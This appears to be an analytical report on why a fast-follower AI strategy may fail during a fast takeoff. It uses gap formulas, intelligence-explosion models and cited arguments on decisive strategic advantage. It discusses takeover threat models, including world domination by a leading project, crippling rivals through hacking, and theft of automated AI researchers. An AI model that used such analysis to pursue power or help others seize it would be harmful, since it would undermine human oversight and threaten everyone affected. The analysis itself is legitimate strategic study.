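# When a Fast-Follower AI Strategy Fails Under Fast Takeoff

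## What a fast follower is betting on

In business, a fast follower is a firm that lets a rival open up a market and then quickly enters it with a similar and usually cheaper product. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers any company or country that chooses to stay a short time behind the leader and copy proven advances instead of paying to be first. Commentators mostly apply it to China, whose developers release models that come close to the best American ones at a fraction of the price. A follower's lag is how far behind the leader it is in time. If the follower's best model today can do what the leader's best model could do eight months ago, the lag is eight months.

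In most industries eight months is not much. Whether it is much in AI depends on how far the leader gets in that time.

### Inputs and takeoff

Developers improve AI models with more computing power, better algorithms and better data. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Computing power, or compute, comes from chips in data centres. Developers use it to train models, to run experiments that show which methods deserve a large training run, and to run finished models for users. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. These gains multiply, so a developer that quadruples its chips and triples the efficiency of its methods has, in effect, twelve times as much compute as before. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use specialised examples and graded tasks to make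 the model good at particular work. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind better algorithms. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement in AI also improves the researchers that make the next one, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) describes it as American frontier laboratories' dominant working theory of how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual work. On that theory, the gains compound, and whoever starts the loop first wins.

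Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, a slow one lasts many years, and some would fall in between. The speed matters a lot to a fast follower, because one that stays eight months behind the leader would enter a six-month takeoff two months after the leader had finished it.

### What following saves

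Most research ideas fail, and the leader pays for the failures. Suppose a laboratory tries twenty training methods at $5 million each and one works. It has spent $100 million to find a method that a rival can reproduce for $5 million after learning it from a published paper or working it out from the finished product. Even knowing only that something is possible helps the follower, because it knows its money will not be wasted.

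The leader also buys chips when they are newest and most expensive, and pays to find the faults in the first cluster of a given size. It may hire specialists to write and grade thousands of training examples, while a follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Distillation saves only part of the cost of data, since Chinese labs still buy specialised training data, as Qian notes.

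In *The State of Chinese AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) writes that chasing Western models is attractive because it is "derisked", but he considers it a trap. Followers catch up with any given achievement, he argues, but by then the frontier has moved, and each increase in scale may make the next catch-up harder. One or two research groups can match a model trained on 128 chips with modest effort, but knowing how to train a model is not enough to match one that takes a million chips and the output of several nuclear power plants. Gwern offered this as an extreme case for the sake of argument, and said that he did not hold it too strongly and knew no Mandarin.

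### What the bet needs

In return for these savings, the follower accepts always being months behind. This is a good trade only if the lag stays bounded. The lag can vary, say from six months one year to eleven the next, but if it grows every year, the follower eventually falls too far behind to be a fast follower.

A fast follower is also betting that nothing irreversible will happen during the lag. The relevant lag is forward-looking: the time F that the follower will need to reach the capability the leader has today. Let U be the time the leader needs to turn that capability into an advantage the follower cannot undo, for example by crippling the follower's weapons or AI programme. The bet is safe while F is shorter than U. If F is ten months, the follower has room to spare when U is three years but has lost if U drops to six months, even though its own performance has not changed.

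The follower must also notice when either condition stops holding and react in time. If it takes a year to conclude that the leader is pulling away and another two to build the data centres it needs, three years pass before it begins to catch up. That delay may be acceptable in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the plan has no fallback.

### Three ways the bet can fail

The simplest way for a fast follower to fail is to keep copying but take longer each time, so that its lag grows from eight months to twelve, then eighteen. Gwern's worry about scale is of this kind.

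The capability gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. The gap is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at one moment, on some stated measure. If the measure doubles every eight months, a follower eight months behind faces a leader twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to two months, an eight-month lag comes to span four doublings, and the leader is sixteen times as capable. A follower that tracks only the lag in months would miss this change.

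Finally, the follower could catch up, but only after the leader has used its advantage. F then exceeds U, and the lag is unbridgeable, meaning that the follower cannot close it with the means it has before the advantage takes effect. How likely this is depends on what a leader would do, and Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, doubts that anyone in the lead has a plan. He lists options for a country with a year's monopoly on AGI: sabotaging the rival's programmes by hacking, lobbying for a ban backed by air strikes, licensing the technology to the rival, or just enjoying the growth until the rival catches up. He suspects that governments would pick whatever stopgap was easiest. The American nuclear monopoly is a rough precedent. As Alvin Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, it lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building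 a bomb. If leaders in AI behave the same way, U will be long because they lack the will to use their advantage, and following is safer than the speed of the technology suggests. But the follower is then relying on its rival's restraint, which is a weaker position than relying on its own ability to catch up.

Calling any of these outcomes a failure assumes that a capability gap matters for power or wealth, which is disputed. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen treats diffusion, meaning how widely an economy uses AI, as what decides the contest. Graylin also holds that advantage passes to whoever best deploys cheap and plentiful AI.

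### Does China follow this strategy?

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the clearest account of a Chinese plan in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He divides the contest into compute, models and applications. The United States has about ten times China's compute, which he converts into a lead of one to two years, and the lead in compute carries over to models. China, on his account, expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. In the meantime it accepts weaker models, keeps the lag to one or two years instead of four or five by smuggling chips and stealing advances, and tries to win on applications such as robots, drones and factories. (Graylin puts the present gap between the two countries' best models at only two or three months.)

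Alexander acknowledges that a lead in drones and humanoid robots counts for much less if American models reach superintelligence while Chinese ones are still approaching it. He infers that Chinese planners do not really believe in recursive self-improvement, since otherwise they would be less relaxed about the lag. The inference is reasonable, but he says his picture of the race comes mostly from personal conversations, and he makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The ten-year figure is also a problem, because a country that needs a decade to make its own chips cannot speed up enough to respond to a takeoff that lasts a few months.

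Gwern had described much the same attitude in November 2024, in a comment that the newsletter Obsolete reprinted under its article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The article attacked an American congressional commission for proposing a Manhattan Project for AGI with almost no evidence that China was racing. Drawing on a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu about his meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, Gwern wrote that nobody there was interested in an arms race and that they had a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years later, scale the results cheaply and take the profits, as the carmaker BYD did to Tesla.

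Hsu's own words do not quite support this. Larks (2024) reposted the comment on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, and one reader replied with the podcast's transcript. In it, Hsu reports confidence that China will not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and speaks of national plans for data centres and chips. Another reader relayed a correction from Hsu, who said that government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier. Hsu, on whose report Gwern relied, therefore thinks that China intends to keep up. But he also allows that it "may not fully catch up" and says that the people he met were not worried about this, which suggests they were not racing.

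Official documents give a mixed picture of whether China aims to lead in AI. The 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to build a "first-mover advantage" and make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). DigiChina's translators warned in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* that such documents tend to be vague and grandiose. The State Council's next major statement, translated in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is about adoption. It aims for over 70% adoption of new AI applications by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. The statement does not mention AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a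 serious state effort to build AGI would need.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, comes closer to Alexander's account. In Euclera's translation, the government promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other key technologies, and a drive to apply AI in every sector. On AGI it commits only to "exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* counts this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, reads the Chinese term as "general-purpose" AI and the goal as a distant one. Qian replies, in effect, that the same passage lists general-purpose large models separately, so the term must mean something more. Her reading of the term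 seems stronger, though nobody disputes that the government has promised only to explore. The AI chapters contain no statement that China intends to stay behind. They call for breakthroughs in fundamental theory and core technologies, and elsewhere the planners promise more money for original and disruptive research.

Some observers doubt that there is a single strategy. Graylin describes a crowd of companies competing for survival, and says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Charles Sun, in the same DigiChina collection, argues that the state shapes incentives through subsidies and procurement but does not direct firms to build particular models. The laboratories do not share a theory either. Qian finds DeepSeek working on models that handle images as well as text, ByteDance and Tencent investing in simulations of the physical world, and several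 prominent scientists convinced that general intelligence needs a body. MiniMax, a company with a purely commercial reputation, claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. That is the company's own figure, and writing code is only part of research, but it weakens the idea that Chinese developers are ignoring self-improvement, the mechanism that would make following dangerous.

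On this evidence, China behaves like a fast follower in frontier models, though its government does not describe itself as one and its companies have not agreed to be one. It is harder to say how much of the lag is a choice. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, where leading Chinese developers discussed how to go from follower to frontrunner, Yao Shunyu of Tencent put hardware first among the obstacles. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese frontier training still relied largely on foreign chips in data centres abroad in mid-2026. A follower that trails to save money can decide to spend more, but to the extent that China trails because it lacks chips, a change of mind in Beijing would not shorten the lag until the chips arrived.

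## How a fixed lag becomes a larger gap when progress speeds up

A short formula gives the size of the capability gap for any lag and any pace of progress. Suppose that some measure of the leader's capability doubles every D months, and that the follower reaches each level L months after the leader. In those L months the leader doubles its capability L/D times, so

gap = 2^(L/D).

If a follower is seven months behind the leader and capability doubles every seven months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. The leader is 3.4 times as capable if the doubling time is four months, 11 times if it is two months, and 128 times if it is one month. Halving the doubling time squares this ratio, even though the follower takes seven months to copy the leader in every case. If the doubling time changes during the lag, the ratio is 2 raised to the number of doublings the leader made in that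 period.

A four-month doubling time is close to the current pace on one widely used measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of how long this horizon takes to double, Daniel Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Eli Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. For a follower seven months behind, Kokotajlo's revision raises the gap from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 3.4. Doubling times of one or two months remain hypothetical and would probably require AI systems that do most AI research themselves.

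### What the ratio measures

A 3.4-fold gap in time horizon means that if the follower's model can manage two-hour tasks, the leader's can manage tasks of nearly seven hours. How much this matters depends on the work. A firm whose jobs take half an hour can use either model and will buy the cheaper one. But an intelligence agency trying to break into a well-defended network may need a chain of steps that would take an expert five hours, which the leader's model can complete and the follower's mostly can't.

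Effective compute, or chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on them, measures inputs. A leader with 3.4 times as much could run 3.4 times as many copies of a given model or put the surplus into a bigger training run, but neither would necessarily make its output 3.4 times as valuable.

The ratio between leader and follower can mislead even on a measure of output. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. It puts the doubling time of uplift minus one at 3.6 months, though Kokotajlo, who defers partly to colleagues, prefers five. Suppose the leader's programmers work three times as fast with AI as without it, so that uplift minus one is 2. A follower two doublings behind, or about seven months at the 3.6-month pace, has 0.5, so its programmers work 1.5 times as fast. The leader's uplift minus one is four times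 the follower's, but its programmers write code only twice as fast.

Some measures have no doubling time. The research group Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a model's score on the index and a benchmark's difficulty together predict how well the model will do on that benchmark. The scale has no natural zero, so the ratio of a score of 160 to one of 150 is meaningless, and the gap is a difference in points. For a fixed lag, this gap grows only in proportion to the leader's speed. A follower seven months behind trails by seven points if the leader gains one point a month, and by fourteen if the leader gains two.

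So whether the figure of 128 is alarming depends on what has grown 128-fold. The safer, general conclusion is that a fixed lag in months becomes a larger gap when progress speeds up, on any measure that keeps rising.

### Looking back and looking ahead

In the formula, L is the backward-looking lag, the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. The fast follower's bet depends on the forward-looking lag, F, which is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present capability. If the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L months late, F equals L even when progress speeds up. F becomes longer than L when the leader accelerates and the follower does not.

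For example, suppose the leader has one unit of capability at month 0 and the follower reaches one unit at month 7. The leader doubles its capability in four months, again in the next two and again in the next one, so it has eight units at month 7. From then on, the leader's capability doubles every month, while the follower's, without this acceleration, doubles every four.

| Month | Follower | Leader | Gap | Backward-looking lag (months) | Forward-looking lag (months) |
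|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 128 | 64 | 7 | 24 |
| 15 | 4 | 2,048 | 512 | 9 | 36 |

Between months 7 and 11, the backward-looking lag stays constant because the follower is still retracing the stretch that the leader covered at the old speed. Meanwhile, the gap grows from 8 to 64 and the forward-looking lag doubles. The follower reaches eight units, the leader's level at month 7, only at month 19. Its backward-looking lag is then twelve months, the same as its forward-looking lag at month 7. The backward-looking lag therefore equals an earlier forward-looking lag, and it understates the current one when the leader accelerates and the follower does not.

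Real estimates already differ in this way, though the difference may be small. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. It also estimated that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after that model's April release, or about five to eight months from July. On that estimate, the forward-looking lag was somewhere between equal to the backward-looking lag and 50% longer. The forecast extrapolates trends and uses a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own version of the index.

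### When the takeoff is as short as the lag

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared lags with the speed of progress to assess whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. His takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches a human being and ends at "strong superintelligence", an intellect vastly greater than that of contemporary humanity combined. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to weeks, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or more. A takeoff of a few months, which this report has so far called fast, is therefore moderate in his terms.

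Bostrom took his lags from six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The gap between the leader and the nearest follower was roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching satellites, 1 for launching people, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. All of these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He concludes that in a fast takeoff the first project would almost certainly finish before any other began, that in a slow takeoff several projects would very probably be taking off at the same time, and that either outcome is possible in a moderate takeoff.

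Six numbers from one rivalry are weak evidence for the lag in AI, and building bombs and rockets takes factories that copying an algorithm does not. Bostrom acknowledges this. He considers mathematical inventions and large software projects closer to AI, but finds it hard to give typical lags for software because developers release it in instalments. His best example is cryptography, which shows that secrecy can also preserve a lead in ideas for years. Academics published two of the field's most important ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

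The moderate case matters most to a fast follower. Bostrom points out that two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart, which a comparison of durations would miss. Suppose takeoff takes a year and the leader enters it six months before the follower. Suppose also that each project needs nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, after which the AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front passes the top and starts down the other side.

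In Bostrom's simplest model of an intelligence explosion, the AI's power I grows at a rate of (c + I) × I, where c is the research effort that people supply and I, after the crossover, is also the AI's own contribution. The two are equal at the crossover. Before it, power doubles every 18 months. Afterwards the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within about 18 months power has grown a thousandfold. If a follower is on the same curve and always six months behind, the leader is 1.3 times as powerful at the crossover, 2.3 times a year later, 8 times after seventeen months, and about 260 times just before the end of the eighteenth month. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and growth would have to slow as the system neared physical limits, if not before. But on any curve that steepens this sharply, most of the gap will open in the last few weeks.

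In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion thread from an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same thread, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Neither reply addresses the case where the leader has passed the crossover and the follower has not, but both make it less likely that a leader builds up a long lead before the crossover.

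### A shorter lead may be enough

Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, with many projects advancing side by side. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this picture for the sake of argument but still gave a probability of at least 30% that a single project could dominate the rest if it chose to.

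Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, one nation could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against the whole world of 1910. If so, a thirty-year lead was enough for dominance in the industrial era. If progress were ten times faster, the same amount of progress would take three years, and if it were a hundred times faster, 0.3 years. In the formula, dominance requires some number of doublings, so the lead it requires shrinks in proportion to D. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common in technology, which is why Kokotajlo thinks even a takeoff lasting several years could produce a winner.

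The reasoning is good, but the numbers are imprecise. He describes a leader whose one-year lead shrinks to six months partway through, and compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. On his own assumptions, the range should be 5 to 50 years. Six months would then equal more than thirty years only if progress were over sixty times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a much stronger requirement than ten times as fast. The historical comparison also concerns nations that were ahead in nearly everything, from steel to aircraft, and had already built the weapons. A laboratory thirty years ahead only in software would still need someone to manufacture its designs.

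Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He mainly doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo reports this concession in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), and answers that small entities often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over a government by lobbying. This disagreement matters little for a contest between the United States and China, because both are major powers.

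Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes a similar conversion for military technology. He credits the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two or three years, and he argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he adds, a lead of "mere months" might be enough, since months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

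But the coalition's lead was in equipment already in the field. A lead in superintelligence is at first a lead in research, and the follower can react until the leader turns that research into something usable. For drones and missile interceptors, that includes building factories. Aschenbrenner's best answer is hacking, which needs no factories and might disable an adversary's forces early. The claim about a lead of mere months depends on how early this could happen, which is a guess.

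He also gives a reason why a leader might deliberately let its lead shrink. If it worried about losing control of its own systems, it might want to stop for, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure they are safe. A two-year lead leaves room for that pause, but with a two-month lead it would probably race on. A follower close behind therefore gains less from the leader's caution than one further back.

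### Months or steps

All these arguments depend on the lead lasting while progress speeds up. Kokotajlo originally thought it would last, but later decided this was his big mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in clock time.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower acquires 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If the follower's pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, it can acquire those 300 ideas in less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would have to be 3,000 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo concludes that holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

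Whether the lead in time shrinks depends on where the progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps its ideas to itself and each one's speed depends on the ideas it has, the distance between the cars grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

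The cars without wind are a follower a constant number of months behind. A follower a constant number of steps behind would correspond to a fixed distance, with each step being, say, one doubling. Most real followers would fall somewhere between the two, so it helps to split the lag into a part T that takes a fixed number of months and a part of s doublings whose duration shrinks as progress speeds up:

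L = T + s × D, and so gap = 2^(T/D + s).

The table compares three followers that are all seven months behind when capability doubles every seven months. One stays seven months behind as the doubling time changes, and another stays one doubling behind. For the third, two of the seven months are fixed and the other five shrink with the doubling time.

| Doubling time (months) | Lag and gap, all fixed in months | Lag and gap, all fixed in steps | Lag and gap, two months fixed |
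|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 months, 2 times | 7 months, 2 times | 7 months, 2 times |
| 4 | 7 months, 3.4 times | 4 months, 2 times | 4.9 months, 2.3 times |
| 2 | 7 months, 11 times | 2 months, 2 times | 3.4 months, 3.3 times |
| 1 | 7 months, 128 times | 1 month, 2 times | 2.7 months, 6.6 times |

If the whole lag is in steps, the gap never grows, however fast the takeoff, so acceleration alone gives the follower no reason to abandon its strategy. If even two months of the lag are fixed, the gap eventually grows without limit, but it takes much longer to become alarming. In that case the follower sees its lag fall from seven months to under three and might reasonably think it is catching up, although the gap has more than tripled.

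Part of a follower's lag probably stays fixed when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks and spying would not speed up ten or a hundred times, because they would still go through people and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States did. Bostrom similarly argues that a project may need many months to switch to a rival's better approach, even if it can watch the rival closely. A leader can also stop publishing and selling its best work, which leaves followers less to learn from.

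The lag might even lengthen. Bostrom grants that imitation favours the follower, but only up to a distance. Just as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front, a follower who trails by too much may be unable to absorb the leader's advances, because they depend on a technology platform it does not have. Once the follower is that far behind, the lag T starts to rise, which increases T/D further.

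However, much of what slows a follower is research, and the follower will have AI to help with that too. Its models will be weaker than the leader's, but they can still help read papers, test guesses about what the leader did and rewrite code. Commercial pressure also works against secrecy, because others can study whatever the leader sells, while a leader that sells nothing forgoes the revenue it needs for chips and may lose out to rivals that do sell.

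Theft could remove most of the lag at once. Aschenbrenner expects whoever leads to gain a decisive advantage, but he also thinks that, with security as it was in 2024, China could trivially infiltrate American laboratories. He expected the American advantage in algorithms to be worth a training cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger within a few years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months if capability doubles every seven months, and a successful theft would avoid that delay. If China stole a finished automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions. A lag can therefore end suddenly, on a date that depends on the leader's security, though this does not show that lags in general are a fixed number of steps.

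Kokotajlo concludes that the original argument was wrong, but he stands by the claim that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress accelerates. When a commenter on the review suggested that the social side of leaking and spying would not keep up with the technology, he agreed that this would help the leader, but thought it unclear whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He also thought that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to win. He presents these as judgements. His figure of 90% public progress was also an assumption, and how much the lead shrinks depends heavily on it. A leader that does most of its own research and publishes little is close to the case of the two cars, where the lag in months stays constant and the gap grows.

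A follower's whole lag is probably constant neither in months nor in steps. Working out a method from a paper should go faster as AI improves, but pouring concrete for a data centre, getting a licence or waiting for a shipment of chips may hardly speed up. The relevant quantity for a follower is therefore T, the sum of the times each part of catching up would take if the research itself took no time. When progress is slow, T can go unnoticed within a tolerable lag of seven months. It begins to dominate the gap only when the doubling time falls to about the length of T.

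## How automated AI research could widen a lead

The gap formula took the leader's doubling time as given. With recursive self-improvement, that time would depend on the leader's own progress.

A developer trains a better model, which takes over more of the research, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. The research improves the developer's software, meaning everything that makes AI better apart from the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they look for the next improvement. None of these steps needs a new chip factory, so one round of this loop could take months or less. If progress keeps accelerating this way on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

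*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies, estimates that OpenAI could run AI equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take it up to eight hours. The estimate is the first number divided by the second. It assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts all the chips OpenAI has for running models, many of which presumably serve customers. But leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even a hundredth of the estimate would be a much larger workforce than theirs.

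### The condition for acceleration

A workforce a thousand times larger would not make progress a thousand times faster. Economists who study innovation describe the relationship with an equation:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−b) · E^a.

A is the level of software, E is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers, human or AI) and c is a constant. The exponent a determines how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if a is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b determines how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless effort increases.

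As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as developers can hire. Once AI does all of it, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(a−b), so growth speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller. The returns to software research, r, equal a/b, so growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1. In historical data, r is the number of times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of cumulative research input.

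Full automation therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce one, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that they may not, if ideas become harder to find or part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. If r were 0.7, for example, a laboratory that automated its research would see a burst of progress from its new workforce and then slow down.

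r determines whether growth accelerates, and k = a − b determines how sharply. Each doubling of A takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research to get an a of 1.40 and a b of 1.01, so k is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace then takes five weeks. However, an a of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would work 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort that the same paper lists among the obstacles. With an a of 0.7 and a b of 0.5, r is still 1.4 but k is only 0.2, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 31 months.

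### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need chips to test ideas for better training methods. OpenAI spent about 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million new researchers have to share it.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models research effort as E = labour^α × (compute for experiments)^(1−α). If compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effort by only 2^α, and growth accelerates only if α × r exceeds 1. If labour and compute matter equally, α is 0.5, so r must exceed 2.

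A developer that divides its budget efficiently spends a share α of it on labour, so spending gives a rough guide to α. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an α of one third, r would have to exceed 3. But the salary estimate comes from a time when all researchers were human, and α stays constant only if labour can replace compute at the rate the formula assumes. If substitution is harder than that, α falls as labour becomes abundant. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

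The size of the experiments needed also matters. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute to run a thousand experiments, each a thousandth the size of its largest training run. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the main model more capable. If experiments have to grow with that model to be informative, the laboratory can still run only a thousand. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software intelligence explosion would then be impossible. They do not know whether experiments have to grow. Small tests can miss what works at large scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models and could get better at it.

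Training also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay before each improvement increases research capability. The longest training runs now take three months or more, so if every round of improvement needed one, a leader six months ahead would be at most two rounds ahead. Each round could still bring a larger improvement than the last. Developers can also shorten the delay by improving an existing model in post-training, or by using efficiency gains to train faster instead of training a larger model.

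### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, which falls between estimates of eight months for training language models and about four months for running them. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

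Whitfill and Anson Ho found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1. Whitfill and Ho measured research effort by counting the authors who had published in each field. This is a loose proxy because researchers in neighbouring fields also contribute.

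Cunningham and colleagues calculate a return to research inputs of exactly 1. They use an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year and assume that research inputs also tripled. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improved tenfold a year when post-training and everything else is included, which would give a return of 2.1 with the same growth in inputs. Their inputs include chips as well as people, so the return to labour alone would be lower in either case.

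The estimates of r could be too high or too low. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers have a lot of compute. Some past progress that looks like better software therefore depended on more chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates could be too low because they leave out post-training and treat a more capable AI as a larger number of average ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Most central estimates are at or above 1, but hardly any would be high enough for the loop to accelerate if compute for experiments counted for half of research effort. Whether the loop accelerates seems to depend more on α than on r.

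### A follower on the same curve

Suppose that k is above 0 and that the follower travels the same path as the leader, L months later. The equation's solution makes A proportional to (T − t)^(−1/k), where t is the current month and T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. (Here T is a date, not the fixed part of a lag.) So

gap = ((T − t + L) / (T − t))^(1/k).

This is the earlier rule (two raised to the number of times the leader doubles during the lag), but with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The table uses k = 0.5 and a six-month lag.

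| Months until T | Time the leader needs for its next doubling (months) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7.0 | 1.6 times |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 1.8 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.9 | 9 times |
| 1 | 0.3 | 49 times |

The follower is six months behind in every row of the table. It has little reason to worry for the first eighteen months, when the gap grows from 1.6 to 4. In the next five months, the gap grows to 49. The follower gets little warning from its own progress, because six months before T it still doubles its software only every 3.5 months, half as fast as the leader.

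This is a toy model. Real software can't become infinitely good, and a particular value of T is not a forecast. The follower needs as many chips as the leader to stay on the same path. With fewer chips, it would run fewer AI researchers and its lag would grow. If it could learn from the leader's discoveries or use the leader's models, its lag would shrink.

### Ceilings on software progress

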